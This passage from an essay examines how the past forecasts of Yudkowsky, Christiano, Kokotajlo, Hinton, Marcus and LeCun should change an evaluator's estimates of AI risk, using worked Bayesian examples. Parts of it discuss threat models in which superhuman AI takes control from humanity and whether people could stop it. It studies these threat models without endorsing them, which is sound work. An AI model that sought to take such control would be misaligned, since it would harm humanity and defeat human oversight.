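Yudkowsky founded what became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and, with the philosopher Nick Bostrom, did more than anyone to develop and popularise the argument that AI might kill us all. By 2022 he was writing that it almost certainly would. Ben Garfinkel, a researcher in AI governance, thought that newcomers were adopting this view out of respect for Yudkowsky, and he responded with *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (2022). He listed Yudkowsky's old forecasts to argue that his probabilities deserve no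 more weight than those of any other clever person who has thought hard about the subject. He mostly did not address the arguments for AI risk themselves.

Around 1999, when he was about twenty, Yudkowsky expected someone to develop nanotechnology, the building of machines atom by atom, by 2010 at the latest, but nobody had done so by then. He thought people were virtually certain to misuse it, and he hoped that superintelligent AI would arrive first. As Garfinkel understands it, this belief was a large part of the reason for founding the institute.

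In 2001 Yudkowsky expected his own small team to develop an AI that would surpass human intelligence between 2005 and 2020, "probably around 2008 or 2010". The team planned a new programming language for this, called Flare, and claimed in its documentation that Flare would solve problems no other language could realistically handle. Garfinkel says he hadn't properly read all the technical work from this period, but he knows of no promising later work that builds on it.

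In 2008 Yudkowsky debated the future of AI with the economist Robin Hanson. Yudkowsky imagined a few programmers with a modest amount of computing power who find some deep insights and write an AI that can rewrite its own code, after which it improves explosively. Hanson thought Yudkowsky was underrating computing power and "content" (roughly, data). Progress since then has depended on enormous quantities of both, so Hanson was closer to the truth on that point. But Hanson also praised Cyc, a project that now looks like a dead end, and Garfinkel thinks some of Yudkowsky's other views were more reasonable than Hanson's. We still don't know whether AI will improve abruptly once it can do its own research, so only part of Yudkowsky's forecast has failed.

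Garfinkel called his examples "cherry-picked" and said that a fuller survey would surely give a better impression of Yudkowsky, so they are limited evidence about his judgment. Suppose Yudkowsky made 30 claims of this size over the years. A judge who is right 80% of the time has a 96% chance of being wrong about at least three of them, and a judge who is right 60% of the time is almost certain to be. A critic who looks for three mistakes will very likely find them in either case, so finding them hardly helps to tell which kind of judge Yudkowsky is.

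The examples would count for much more if they were the main beliefs behind Yudkowsky's work at the time. If the nanotechnology and small-team forecasts were the two central claims of his early career, the weaker judge would be four times as likely as the better one to get both wrong (16% against 4%, assuming the two are independent). Garfinkel's original impression was similar. After reading many old mailing lists and essays, he had come to think that a dramatic, overconfident belief had guided Yudkowsky at every stage. He later explained that he had dropped this claim from the post because he wasn't sure he could defend it without a thorough survey. A commenter added that the two clearest examples come from the same very early stage.

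Garfinkel's better argument is that Yudkowsky's nanotechnology forecast resembles his current one about AI. In both cases Yudkowsky was unusually confident that a new technology would soon kill everyone. This makes the two judgements more alike than most pairs in a forecasting record, although they are more than twenty years apart and Yudkowsky has disowned his work from before 2003. Garfinkel doesn't find the disavowal very reassuring because, as he remembers it, Yudkowsky regretted overlooking how hard it would be to make AI safe but didn't discuss why his dates had been wrong.

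These examples should lower an evaluator's trust in Yudkowsky's dates and stated confidence. As with Nora's theory, they should lower the evaluator's estimate of the danger only as far as it rested on trust in him. It needn't rest on that, because Yudkowsky doesn't ask people to defer to him and has published his reasons at length, so the evaluator can judge those instead. Garfinkel himself put the risk this century in the low-to-mid single digits of percent, which he called extremely high.

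Garfinkel also objected to the arguments themselves. He thought the case Yudkowsky had made by the early 2010s depended on a very sudden improvement in AI and had gaps too large to justify the roughly 50% chance of doom that Yudkowsky remembers giving at the time. This objection counts against the theory no matter who proposed it.

### Is a mixed record the price of original ideas?

The AI researcher Richard Ngo agreed that people were relying too much on Yudkowsky and that Yudkowsky was overconfident, but he strongly disagreed with Garfinkel's post. He replied that anyone who breaks new ground will have a mixed record, and that most people without a mixed record have never made any big claims. He thought the main reason to defer to somebody on a question this large is to learn which ideas to take seriously, and that the exact probabilities matter much less. He also worried that counting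 mistakes rewards people who play safe and repeat the general opinion. If everyone defers to them, they are relying on people who are themselves deferring to others.

He illustrated this with an organisation whose value depends mainly on whether a few of Yudkowsky's key claims are true. Suppose that Yudkowsky thinks they are 90% likely to be true and Ngo thinks they are 10% likely. A funder who trusted only Yudkowsky would value the organisation nine times as highly as one who trusted only Ngo. But a sensible funder would do neither. She might halve Yudkowsky's figure to correct for overconfidence and give the result 30% of the weight, leaving 70% for researchers who agree with Ngo:

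$$0.3 \times (0.9 \times 0.5) + 0.7 \times 0.1 = 0.205$$

That is about twice the 0.1 she would get by treating Yudkowsky as just another researcher. Ngo thought a factor of two was small compared with the other uncertainties in funding this kind of work, so arguing about how much weight Yudkowsky deserves has little practical effect.

Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, thought something was wrong with this calculation. By the same method, a supporter of treating children for intestinal worms who was 70% sure of the case for it and a critic who was 50% sure could disagree about its value by at most a factor of 1.4. Real disagreements about what to fund are often much larger. Shah's own example was work to prevent catastrophic pandemics, which protects humanity's future only if AI doesn't destroy it first. Someone who accepts a 99.99% chance of doom from AI will think this work 10,000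 times less valuable than it would be without that danger, while someone who puts the chance below 50% will discount it by less than half. Others doubted that Yudkowsky's considered figure was as high as 99.99%, and one guessed about 95%, which would still reduce the value of the work by a factor of 20.

Shah's factor of 10,000 applies to someone who adopts Yudkowsky's figure outright. If a funder gives his view only some weight, it affects her estimates far more for projects he favors than for those he dismisses. Suppose she gives 30% of the weight to a view on which pandemic work is worthless and 70% to a view on which it keeps half its value. The work then keeps 35% of its full value instead of 50%, a drop of less than a third. If the minority view is instead that some other project is 1,000 times as valuable as everyone else thinks, giving it 30% of the weight makes the project look about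 300 times as valuable.

Ngo later proposed a different method, in which the funder works out what she should do under each worldview and looks for a compromise. Shah thought this reasonable, but pointed out that lowering a worldview's weight from 0.5 to 0.3 would still redirect a fifth of her resources. This seems right, so a person's record matters in practice under Ngo's method too.

Garfinkel replied to Ngo that original thinkers are not necessarily accurate. The first person to take seriously the theory that covid leaked from a laboratory may not be the best judge of whether it did. Pioneers may be attached to their theories, and some are early only because they became confident before there was enough evidence. Similarly, the reckless forecasters in Denrell and Fang's study were often the first to predict an extreme event.

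Ngo is right that mistakes don't disqualify a pioneer, but a pioneer's probabilities aren't necessarily good. Another commenter seemed to combine the two views sensibly. He thought Yudkowsky was the best person in the world to listen to on AI risk between about 2004 and 2014, but that readers should move towards his probabilities without adopting them. For example, they might conclude that we are probably doomed, but not that the chance of doom is 99%.

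Ngo also argued that the effective altruism community's move towards Yudkowsky's views was better evidence than anything on Garfinkel's list. That shift would be good evidence if members had weighed the arguments independently, but some changed their minds partly because they admired Yudkowsky, as Garfinkel had originally worried. Commenters had a similar exchange about Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, who shares Yudkowsky's very high estimate. When one presented Soares as a second able person who had reached the same conclusion, another replied that MIRI was unlikely to have chosen a director who disagreed.

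### Two forecasts about the Mathematical Olympiad

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who has long argued with Yudkowsky, thinks that progress will probably be gradual even as AI overtakes people. Yudkowsky expects a *hard takeoff*, a sudden jump from roughly human ability to far beyond it. In late 2021 they looked for a question they disagreed on that would be settled soon, and they found one about the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school pupils. Christiano's *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022) records their forecasts. Christiano put the chance that an AI would reach the gold-medal standard by 2025 at 8%, and Yudkowsky put it at 16% or more. Christiano also gave a 4% chance that an AI would solve a contest's hardest problem by then, but Yudkowsky gave no figure for that.

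In July 2025 Google and OpenAI announced that their systems had each solved five of the six problems and scored 35 points out of 42, the minimum for gold. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* (2025) reports that the contest's graders marked Google's solutions, while OpenAI arranged its own marking. The prediction market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* settled as "yes" in December after Christiano confirmed the result. Neither system solved the sixth problem, the hardest under Christiano's rule, so he was right to doubt that an AI would solve it.

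Yudkowsky gave an AI gold medal a 16% chance and Christiano gave it 8%, so the win was twice as probable on Yudkowsky's forecast. If no AI had won gold, that result would have been about 1.1 times as probable on Christiano's forecast (92% against 84%). Christiano said in advance that a win would earn Yudkowsky "1 bit of epistemic credit", which means a factor of two. He first suggested that an observer who had trusted them equally should now give Yudkowsky twice as much weight as him, but he later moved this to a footnote and said it would also be reasonable not to update much. A commenter thought the right factor was closer to 1.05, since neither man had spent much time on the question.

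Yudkowsky's forecast was a modest success even if we take the factor of two between his probability and Christiano's at face value. Both thought the event would probably not happen, and a commenter who posted a forecast of 30% before the contest did better than either. Another commenter believed that most people working in deep learning would have gone higher than 16%. This made Christiano uneasy, because he would have preferred Yudkowsky to be the one with the unusual opinion. Yudkowsky did much better than the superforecasters in the 2022 tournament, and Christiano did about as well as its experts.

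How much the Olympiad result supports a hard takeoff depends on whether it tested the kind of judgement needed to predict takeoff. Suppose Eva began by thinking Yudkowsky and Christiano equally likely to be the better judge of takeoff. She would give a hard takeoff a 60% chance if it was Yudkowsky and 30% if it was Christiano, so she starts at 45%. If the Olympiad had tested exactly this kind of judgement, her probability that Yudkowsky was the better judge would rise to two thirds, and her probability of a hard takeoff to 50%. If she thinks there is only a one in five chance that it did, her probability of a hard takeoff rises to 46%.

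Christiano gave reasons for thinking the connection was weak. He described his forecast as mostly an intuition about a field he had never worked in. The two men were optimistic about similar methods for proving theorems, and there was hardly any trend to extrapolate. Companies had also invested little in theorem proving, so a sudden gain there would be weak evidence about fields where many people are already competing.

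Christiano did expect to learn something from the event itself, apart from who had predicted it. He wrote that an AI gold medal might raise his probability of a hard takeoff from 30% to 50%, which implies that the medal was about 2.3 times as probable if a hard takeoff was coming as if one wasn't. But he added that he would change his mind by less if the systems couldn't solve the hardest problems, and they couldn't. *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, gives a further reason for caution. The coach of the American team rates Olympiad problems for difficulty, and he rated five of the 2025 problems between 5 and 25 and the sixth at 50. Only one other contest since 2000 has had so many problems at 25 or below. Epoch AI concluded that the five were no harder than problems that AI systems could already solve, so the medal showed more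 about reliability than about new abilities. Christiano had allowed for an easy year, which was partly why he thought a gold medal twice as likely as a solution to the hardest problem.

Yudkowsky and Christiano tried to find better tests. Yudkowsky named events that he thought more likely on Christiano's view than on his own, such as the world economy doubling within a four-year period before the world ends. Christiano was willing to bet on fast growth, but Yudkowsky could collect on such a bet only when the end was already near. They also looked for an event that Yudkowsky thought very unlikely, so that he would be badly wrong if it happened, but they found no clear disagreement that would be settled in time.

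### Kokotajlo's essay and AI 2027

Kokotajlo's record is more impressive because he committed himself to much more. He thought that most storytellers choose an ending and work backwards from it, so he wrote *What 2026 looks like* forwards, one year at a time. In *Evaluating "What 2026 Looks Like" So Far* (2025), an outside reader graded everything the essay had forecast for 2022 to 2024.

| Year | Correct | Partly correct or ambiguous | Wrong | Share fully correct |
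|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 78% |
| 2023 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 50% |
| 2024 | 7 | 4 | 5 | 44% |
| All | 19 | 9 | 7 | 54% |

The published totals for the two middle columns are each one lower than the totals here, which are the sums of the yearly rows. The grader called the results impressive and thought Kokotajlo had got the overall pace of progress right. The grading isn't completely independent, because the grader changed several scores after showing them to Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*. Lifland hadn't checked all of the scores.

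Without the nine partial results, the record is 19 correct forecasts and seven wrong ones. If the forecasts were independent, someone who is right 70% of the time would be about 17 times as likely to produce this record as someone who is right half the time. But many of the forecasts depended on the same assumption, that language models would keep improving as they grew. If they came in groups of five with a correlation of 0.5 within each group, the 26 forecasts would provide about as much evidence as nine independent ones, and the ratio would fall to about 2.6.

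Half the time may also be the wrong standard. After *AI 2027* came out, one reader wondered whether the best-informed people of 2021 would have found Kokotajlo's 2021 essay a rather boring default. If so, its success is good evidence for what they all believed about larger models, and weaker evidence that Kokotajlo forecasts better than other insiders. We would need their forecasts from 2021 to know.

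The essay stopped at 2026. Kokotajlo later said he had meant to continue until AI matched and then surpassed people at everything, but "chickened out". His successful forecasts therefore cover the years before AI can do its own research, and the alarming events in *AI 2027* come after that.

The earlier success gives fairly strong support to the scenario's forecasts of higher spending and better agents, because they extend the same trends. It gives weaker support to the claim that these agents will speed up AI research, because nothing in the 2021 essay tested how much a good coding agent helps an AI company. It gives hardly any support to the claim that superhuman systems will be able to take control from humanity, which depends on what goals AI systems will have and whether people can stop them. With the figures used earlier for Nora, a record with a ratio of 2.6 would raise the probability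 of a closely linked claim from 32% to 41%, and that of a loosely linked claim from 31.5% to only 32.6%.

In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland says the scenario's overall timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when the team started writing. Kokotajlo's record is therefore more relevant to the dates than to the parts his colleagues contributed. The dates were also less firm than the title *AI 2027* suggests, since Astral Codex Ten announced the scenario under the subtitle "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated".

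Lifland also said that a vague story is more likely to be true than a detailed one, but he thought it useful to work through a specific story even if it was unlikely. If a scenario has ten steps and each has an 85% chance of following from the one before, the whole story has only about a 20% chance of coming true. A wrong detail is therefore weak evidence against the general view behind the scenario, but readers should be less confident in the complete story than in its most plausible steps.

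*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), the AI Futures Project's assessment of its own scenario, found that progress on the quantities it could measure was about 65% as fast as predicted. If everything in the scenario took correspondingly longer, superintelligence would arrive around the middle of 2029 instead of early 2028. This is only a rough guide, because the scenario assumes that progress speeds up.

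Computing power had grown mostly as predicted, except possibly for the largest single training run. The authors' best guess was that no company had done a substantially larger run than OpenAI's for GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, but they were very unsure.

The weakest part of the assessment concerns uplift, the amount by which AI speeds up programmers' work. A reader pointed out that the takeoff forecast depends heavily on uplift, and that individual users report speed-ups from 30% to 700% for a single model. AI Futures Project replied that its estimate for early 2025 had been too high. It had published the scenario before METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, released a study in which AI tools slowed programmers down. The theory rests on AI accelerating AI research, so uplift matters more to it than any other quantity, but uplift is also one of the hardest to measure.

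A discussion under an outside assessment on the blog Second Thoughts shows what a single score can hide. Uplift had scored only 17%. Someone who appeared to be one of the scenario's authors replied that this was mostly because they had revised their estimate of the starting uplift, and only partly because uplift had grown slowly. Another commenter had quoted a score of 80% for AI companies' revenue. The person replying explained that this was an average of revenue and company valuations, and that revenue alone was ahead of the forecast.

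Authors who grade their own work have a motive to be generous, but 65% is not a very flattering result. A more serious problem is that the scenario and rival forecasts mostly agreed about 2025. Someone who thinks AI will never accelerate its own development could also have forecast larger data centres and better agents. So the slow pace in 2025 is a reason to move the scenario's dates back, but much weaker evidence about whether an intelligence explosion will happen.

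Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that people who expected AI to match humans before 2030 tended to forecast higher benchmark scores for 2025 than people who expected it later. But two forecasters can agree about the scores and disagree about how much they matter. Epoch AI describes this as a crucial difference between Lifland and the people at the company Mechanize, who have longer timelines. An accurate forecast of test scores would not show which of them is right.

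Kokotajlo's errors also changed direction between the two forecasts. In the 2021 essay, he predicted that the chip restrictions and the first AI to beat people at the board game Diplomacy would come later than they did. He expected the Diplomacy AI in 2025, and it came in late 2022. In *AI 2027*, the measured quantities reached their predicted levels later than forecast. An evaluator therefore can't correct his next forecast just by shifting every date by a fixed amount.

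### Hinton and the radiologists

Geoffrey Hinton shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, the technology behind today's AI. In 2016 he told a conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists because it was "completely obvious" that deep learning would outperform them within five years, though he said it might take ten. Ten years later, hospitals are still training and hiring radiologists, who use AI for parts of their work.

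Hinton has since said that he spoke too broadly, that he was thinking only of reading images, and that he was wrong about the timing but not the direction. This defense is partly fair, because software now matches specialists on some narrow tasks, such as finding particular abnormalities in a scan. But his advice to stop training radiologists assumed that reading images was most of the job. Radiologists also decide which scans to order, consult other doctors and take responsibility for mistakes, and hospitals adopt new tools slowly. He gave the advice with great confidence, and a student who followed it would have given up a good career unnecessarily.

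Since leaving Google in 2023, Hinton has warned that AI may become more intelligent than people and take control from them. He has estimated a 10% to 20% chance that it will wipe out humanity within about thirty years. Critics often respond by citing his prediction about radiologists, and his defenders answer that he was right about neural networks for decades while most AI researchers dismissed them.

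Both sides cite real evidence, but it has little bearing on the chance of extinction. Hinton's work on neural networks is strong evidence that he understands what they can learn. His radiology forecast is evidence that he is a poor judge of how quickly a new ability will change a profession. The chance of extinction also depends on whether very capable systems would try to take control and whether anyone could stop them, and neither the work nor the forecast tests his judgement about that.

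Suppose Eva thinks that claims a speaker calls completely obvious fail 5% of the time if the speaker has good judgement on the subject and 40% of the time if not. The failure of Hinton's radiology forecast then lowers her probability that he has good judgement about professions from 50% to 11%. Suppose she would also give extinction a 15% chance if his judgement on that subject is good and 5% if it isn't, which puts her at 10% before she hears about the radiology forecast. If she thinks there is a 10% chance that both claims rest on the same judgement, her estimate falls to 9.6%, and if she thinks there is a 50% chance, it falls to about 8%.

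The larger drop is appropriate if she thinks Hinton's warning depends mainly on how soon AI will overtake people. His record on timing is mixed. In 2016 he expected AI to replace radiologists too soon. In 2023 he said he had until recently thought AI more intelligent than people was 30 to 50 years away or even longer, but no longer believed this. By his own account, then, he had been too cautious about AI in general. Someone who discounts his dates because of the radiology forecast should therefore be unsure whether the true date is earlier or later than the one he gives.

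## The records of people who doubt AI forecasts

People who doubt the warnings about AI often cite Hinton's radiology forecast. They have made forecasts of their own, and an evaluator can also ask how hard those were, who graded them, and whether they tested the judgement behind the doubters' theories.

### Doubting the ability and doubting the danger

An AI sceptic may hold one or both of two theories. The first is that current methods, mainly large language models that companies train with ever more data and computing power, will not reach human-level ability. The second is that advanced AI would not be dangerous, because people could control it. Neither implies the other, since someone could expect human-level AI to take fifty years and still be dangerous, or to arrive next year and stay under human control.

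Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor of psychology at New York University, holds the first theory but still worries about AI. *AI expert Gary Marcus warns 'reckless' technology could lead to deaths* (Moriarty, 2026) reports his view that AI will cost lives and that companies can't be left to regulate themselves. A month later he told an audience in Rome that people should boycott AI until the companies fix it, and called for global governance (ANSA, *Gary Marcus, 'boicottare l'IA finché le aziende non la mettono a posto'*, 2026). In September 2023, however, he spoke of "catastrophic risk rather than existential risk" (Improve the News, *Gary Marcus*).

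Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks and formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, holds both theories. Lex Fridman opened a March 2024 interview with him by summarising his view as that human-level AI will come one day, will be good, and will not escape human control. The Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun* contains the conversation.

The chance of losing control of AI is the chance that sufficiently capable systems arrive, multiplied by the chance that people can't control them if they do. A capability sceptic's mistakes are relevant to the first number, but they are relevant to the second only if the same judgement or a shared premise produced the sceptic's opinions on both.

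### Marcus's yearly predictions

In March 2024 Marcus posted seven predictions for the year, including "Price wars", "No robust solution to hallucinations" (confident false statements) and "No massive advance (no GPT-5, or disappointing GPT-5)". In *25 AI Predictions for 2025* he judged that all seven "were pretty much right on the money", with a possible caveat for o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI had announced but not released.

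A critic who graded the same list gave Marcus 3.25 out of seven. The critic thought that reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, were a massive advance. Marcus found the grading uncharitable, and on GPT-5 he had a point. In January 2024 a prediction market put the chance of GPT-5 appearing before 2025 at 76%, and it didn't appear. If Marcus was 80% confident that it wouldn't, he gave the actual outcome more than three times the probability the market did. But he had used a product's name to stand for progress in general, and a good deal of progress came that year under other names.

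His list for 2025 had 25 predictions, sorted by confidence.

| Marcus's words | Confidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| "We will not see artificial general intelligence this year" | High | Hit |
| "Few if any radiologists will be replaced by AI" | High | Hit |
| Agents will be "endlessly hyped throughout 2025 but far from reliable" | High | Mostly a hit; he allowed for "very narrow use cases" |
| "valuations for major AI companies start to fall" | Medium | Miss |
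| "Neurosymbolic AI will become much more prominent" | Medium | Depends on what counts as neurosymbolic |
| "There could continue to be no 'GPT-5 level' model" | Low | Disputed; GPT-5 came out in August, and he found it underwhelming |

In *six or seven predictions for ai 2026*, he counted 16 of his 17 high-confidence predictions as correct. Some of these predictions have outside support. In *Why Didn't AI "Join the Workforce" in 2025?*, Newport describes an agent that spent fourteen minutes failing to choose a value from a drop-down menu, though he treats coding agents as an exception.

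The 17 were mostly easy, however. About half of them say that something will "continue", such as copyright lawsuits or hallucinations. Suppose a good judge gets predictions like these right 95% of the time and an ordinary newspaper reader 90% of the time. Then 16 out of 17 is

$$\left(\frac{0.95}{0.90}\right)^{16} \times \frac{0.05}{0.10} \approx 1.2$$

times as probable from the good judge, which is almost no evidence. Metaculus' *Gary Marcus's AI Forecasts*, a page on a forecasting site, showed only a 4% chance of artificial general intelligence in 2025, although by then it was already October.

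Marcus deserves more credit if we compare him with the people he was contradicting. He set his list against Elon Musk's guess that AI would be smarter than any one human by around the end of 2025. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) includes five settled forecasts, among them Musk's, Hinton's on radiologists, and Sam Altman's that agents would join the workforce in 2025. Four of the five failed, and the one that succeeded was that an AI would win a gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad. So Marcus was right where some famous and well-informed people were wrong. But the Ledger's list consists of the most publicized forecasts, and anyone who answered "no" to all five without knowing anything about AI would also have scored four out of five.

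Feedbagel summarises a much larger dataset by Dave Goldblatt, who extracted 2,218 testable claims from 474 of Marcus's posts and had Claude and ChatGPT score them as of March 2026. Marcus was more often right than wrong on the checkable claims, and did best on specific technical criticisms. The dataset avoids the cherry-picking that weakened Garfinkel's case against Yudkowsky, but it doesn't adjust for how hard each claim was to get right, and a claim repeated in fifty posts may count fifty times.

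Gary Marcus's clear misses are mostly about money. He doubted that OpenAI would get another big funding round, and admitted he was "flat out wrong about investors" after it raised one at a valuation above $150 billion. Since 2023 he has also suggested that OpenAI might be the WeWork of AI, after the office-sharing company whose value collapsed. That forecast has no deadline, and his comparison keeps changing. Asianet Newsable's *Gary Marcus Warns OpenAI Could Become 'WeWork Of AI'* reports that in November 2026 he pointed out that WeWork never completed its initial share offering and that OpenAI keeps delaying its own. In Rome the same month, he said WeWork failed after its stock market listing. (WeWork abandoned an offering in 2019, listed by another route in 2021 and went bankrupt in 2023.) If both versions are allowed, OpenAI can fulfil the forecast whether or not it lists its shares.

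He has a separate, smaller record of predicting harm. He says that events confirmed his December 2022 prediction of deaths associated with chatbots. That month he also warned about AI-generated misinformation, but two years later he conceded that its effects had been "less than I feared". This is the record to use in judging his warnings, but it is too short to show much.

### Marcus and the Riemann proof

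Marcus predicted that artificial general intelligence would not arrive "in 2026 (or 7)" and that home robots would be "all demo and very little product" in 2026. He also expected people to remember 2025 as "the year of the peak bubble". A stock market correction came, but not until November 2026.

On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a statement about prime numbers that many mathematicians considered the most important open problem. He supplied the proof in Lean, a programming language that checks each step mechanically. Singal (2026) reports in *The Strange, Dark Tale Of The Woman* that the organisations behind Lean and its library declared "full confidence" in the proof the next day. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Yudkowsky as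 saying that a week earlier forecasters had still expected a proof around 2035.

Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with help of Claude!*, called the result "truly, genuinely amazing" but denied that it meant artificial general intelligence had arrived. He thought current AI could not have done it without Alpöge. He also stressed that Claude had help from Lean and a library of over two million lines of checked mathematics, which fields like medicine don't have. He compared the proof to the chess computer Deep Blue's victory over Garry Kasparov in 1997, which didn't lead to much else.

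Some of Marcus's details haven't held up well. He wrote that Alpöge's guidance took months, but Engadget's *Anthropic employee claims to have proven the most famous math problem* gives six weeks, and Singal notes that Alpöge gave Claude more credit than he gave himself. Marcus also called the 250,000 pages "hardly elegant", but by 26 November Anthropic had used Claude to cut the Lean code from 17.4 million lines to 76,000, according to Mowshowitz in *AI #196*. Still, Marcus accepted the proof within two days. Singal describes other sceptics who spread a self-described physics graduate student's claim to have found a fatal flaw, and they deserve to lose trust for it.

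The proof doesn't contradict any item on his yearly lists. He had predicted that "Reasoning flubs will continue to haunt generative AI", which can be true of a system that proves a great theorem and also miscounts letters. The successes of that prediction showed only that the models were still unreliable, so an evaluator who took them as evidence that language models can't reason well would have been misled.

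Marcus's better claim is that he predicted in 2024 that methods whose answers a machine can verify would help mathematics more than other fields. Yudkowsky partly agrees. He expects the methods behind the proof to work on anything that can definitely be tested, but he thinks that includes improving AI. They disagree about how much of the important work is easy to test, which proving a theorem can't settle.

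### LeCun's claims and tests

LeCun made his best-known wrong prediction in an earlier interview with Fridman, in January 2022. He said that no text explains that an object resting on a table will move if someone pushes the table, and that even a "GPT-5000" would never learn this from text. GPT-4 could explain it easily in 2023.

LeCun has been more consistent about a harder test. In March 2024 he said that language models can pass the bar exam but can't learn to drive in 20 hours like any 17-year-old, or clear a dinner table like any 10-year-old (*Highlights from Lex Fridman's interview of Yann LeCun*). When Musk greeted the Riemann proof as the arrival of superintelligence, LeCun replied that AI still couldn't drive anywhere in all conditions, which most 17-year-olds can learn in 20 hours of practice. NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'*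 (2026) prints his post and some replies, including one that the 17-year-old has had 17 years of training. LeCun would presumably agree, since he thinks that children learn how the world works by watching it. He named this test before the recent successes and has kept to it, which few people in these arguments have done.

His argument from quantities of data has changed more than he lets on. In 2024 he estimated that a four-year-old has taken in about $10^{15}$ bytes through the eyes, and that a language model trains on about $2 \times 10^{13}$ bytes of text. The child was ahead by a factor of 50. IT之家's *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练 AI 永远无法达到人类水平智能*, a Chinese news report of 30 November 2026, gives his newer figures. A child is awake for 16,000 hours in four years and receives about 2 megabytes a second, which comes to

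$$16{,}000 \times 3{,}600 \times 2 \text{ MB} \approx 115 \text{ terabytes, or about } 10^{14} \text{ bytes}$$

and the largest models now train on roughly the same amount of text. The text grew fivefold, and LeCun cut his estimate of what the optic nerve carries from 20 megabytes a second to 2. The two amounts are now equal, so the quantity of data can't explain why a child understands the physical world better than a model does. The argument has to depend on the *kind* of data, as he also says it does.

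He concludes that training on text alone will never produce human-level AI. Even if he is right, we would learn little about current methods, because the leading models also learn from images and by trial and error on problems with checkable answers. His broader claim is that language models are a dead end, and he left Meta to build an alternative, world models, at his own startup (Dina, 2026, *A toddler beats ChatGPT*). An evaluator should give his claim less weight because of his financial interest in the alternative, as she would with claims by executives who sell language models.

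In *Learning Abstractions*, a conversation that *Dædalus* published in 2026, LeCun also admits to having been surprised. He says he had long advocated self-supervised learning, in which a system learns by predicting parts of its data, but did not expect it to succeed mainly with language. He was right about the method, but his error about where it would work is the one that matters for his view of language models.

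He thinks AI is controllable mostly for other reasons. He told Fridman in 2024 that human-level AI will arrive gradually rather than in a single event. He said the wish to dominate evolved in social species and won't appear in machines unless someone builds it in, and that engineers will give AI systems objectives and guardrails and improve them over time, as they did with jet engines. His mistake about the table isn't relevant to whether intelligent machines would want power, but it is somewhat relevant to his claim that progress will be gradual, because someone who has been surprised by progress may expect more warning than we will get.

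The guardrails LeCun has in mind are for systems that plan towards objectives set by their designers, which he wants to build instead of language models. If he is wrong about capability and language models do reach human level, the first very capable systems won't be the kind he has argued are controllable. His argument about control could be right about his own designs without giving any reassurance about other people's.

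### A mixed record

Suppose the head of a company announces that its AI will run a large firm's accounts department unaided within a year. Lena, a sceptic, says that the company will miss the deadline and that no AI will even pass the full accountancy exams by then. The company misses the deadline, but its AI passes the exams.

Lena also believes two theories, that current methods will never match human professionals and that advanced AI would be easy to control. Eva starts with a 50% trust in Lena's judgement of AI. She thinks a good judge would be right about such a deadline 90% of the time and a poor one 75%, since most ambitious deadlines slip. She thinks a good judge would be wrong about the exams 10% of the time and a poor one 40%. The odds that Lena judges well go from 1 to 1.2 after the missed deadline, and then to

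$$1.2 \times \frac{0.10}{0.40} = 0.3$$

The two results are also direct evidence about the theory about current methods. Eva thinks a missed deadline is 1.25 times as likely if the theory is true as if it is false, and the exam pass is half as likely. Before the results, she would have given the theory a 60% chance if Lena judges well and 40% if she doesn't. She would have given the theory about control, which neither result is direct evidence about, 55% and 50%.

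| | Trust in Lena | Current methods will fall short | Advanced AI would be easy to control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 50% | 50% | 52.5% |
| After the missed deadline | 55% | 56% | 52.7% |
| After the exam pass | 23% | 34% | 51.2% |

Lena was right once and wrong once, but the two predictions don't count equally, because the deadline was easy to call and the exams were not. The exam pass is direct evidence about current methods, and it is also evidence about Lena's judgment.

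The probability of the theory about control hardly changes. Yet Eva should worry more about AI than before, because the chance that someone builds AI as good as human professionals has risen from 50% to 66%. The chance that such systems arrive and are hard to control has risen from about a quarter to about a third, almost entirely because of the exams. A sceptic like Marcus, who never claimed that advanced AI would be safe, would have to accept the same conclusion.

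The company head misled anyone who relied on the date. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI and careers, reviewed 18 months of forecasts. He found that company leaders were only a little too optimistic, and that readers would have done quite well by taking "six months" to mean six to 18 months. He also found that superforecasters, the public and, to a lesser degree, AI experts had underestimated AI progress. If that is right, many sceptics, like Lena, were right about dates but wrong about abilities.

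The sceptics have a stronger record on what AI does outside the laboratory. In *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology*, Hanania thinks the forecast that AI would improve very fast was clearly correct, but he can't yet see the predicted transformation of the world in growth or job losses. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues from OpenAI's and Google's internal data that AI handles far shorter tasks in real work than benchmarks suggest, and that the gap widened between June and October 2026. This supports Marcus on reliability, though Naam also calls the forecasters he criticises "stunningly accurate" in many cases.

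### Symptoms and diagnosis

A sceptic can answer all these misses by saying that a criticism may be right even if an example used to support it fails. Marcus used to publish questions that GPT models got wrong, and Scott Alexander pointed out, in remarks collected in Scene Wiki's *Gary Marcus*, that later models soon fixed most of the flaws. In Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 228*, Alexander noted Marcus's complaint that he had never taken such failures to *prove* the approach wrong. Marcus saw them as signs that neural networks don't reason reliably without help from explicit rules and symbols.

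Defenders of a theory about AI's limits can logically deny that a repaired flaw counts against it, but then they can't count a persisting flaw in its favor. Those who cite every remaining hallucination and dismiss every repaired flaw are doing the same thing as forecasters who remember only their successful predictions.

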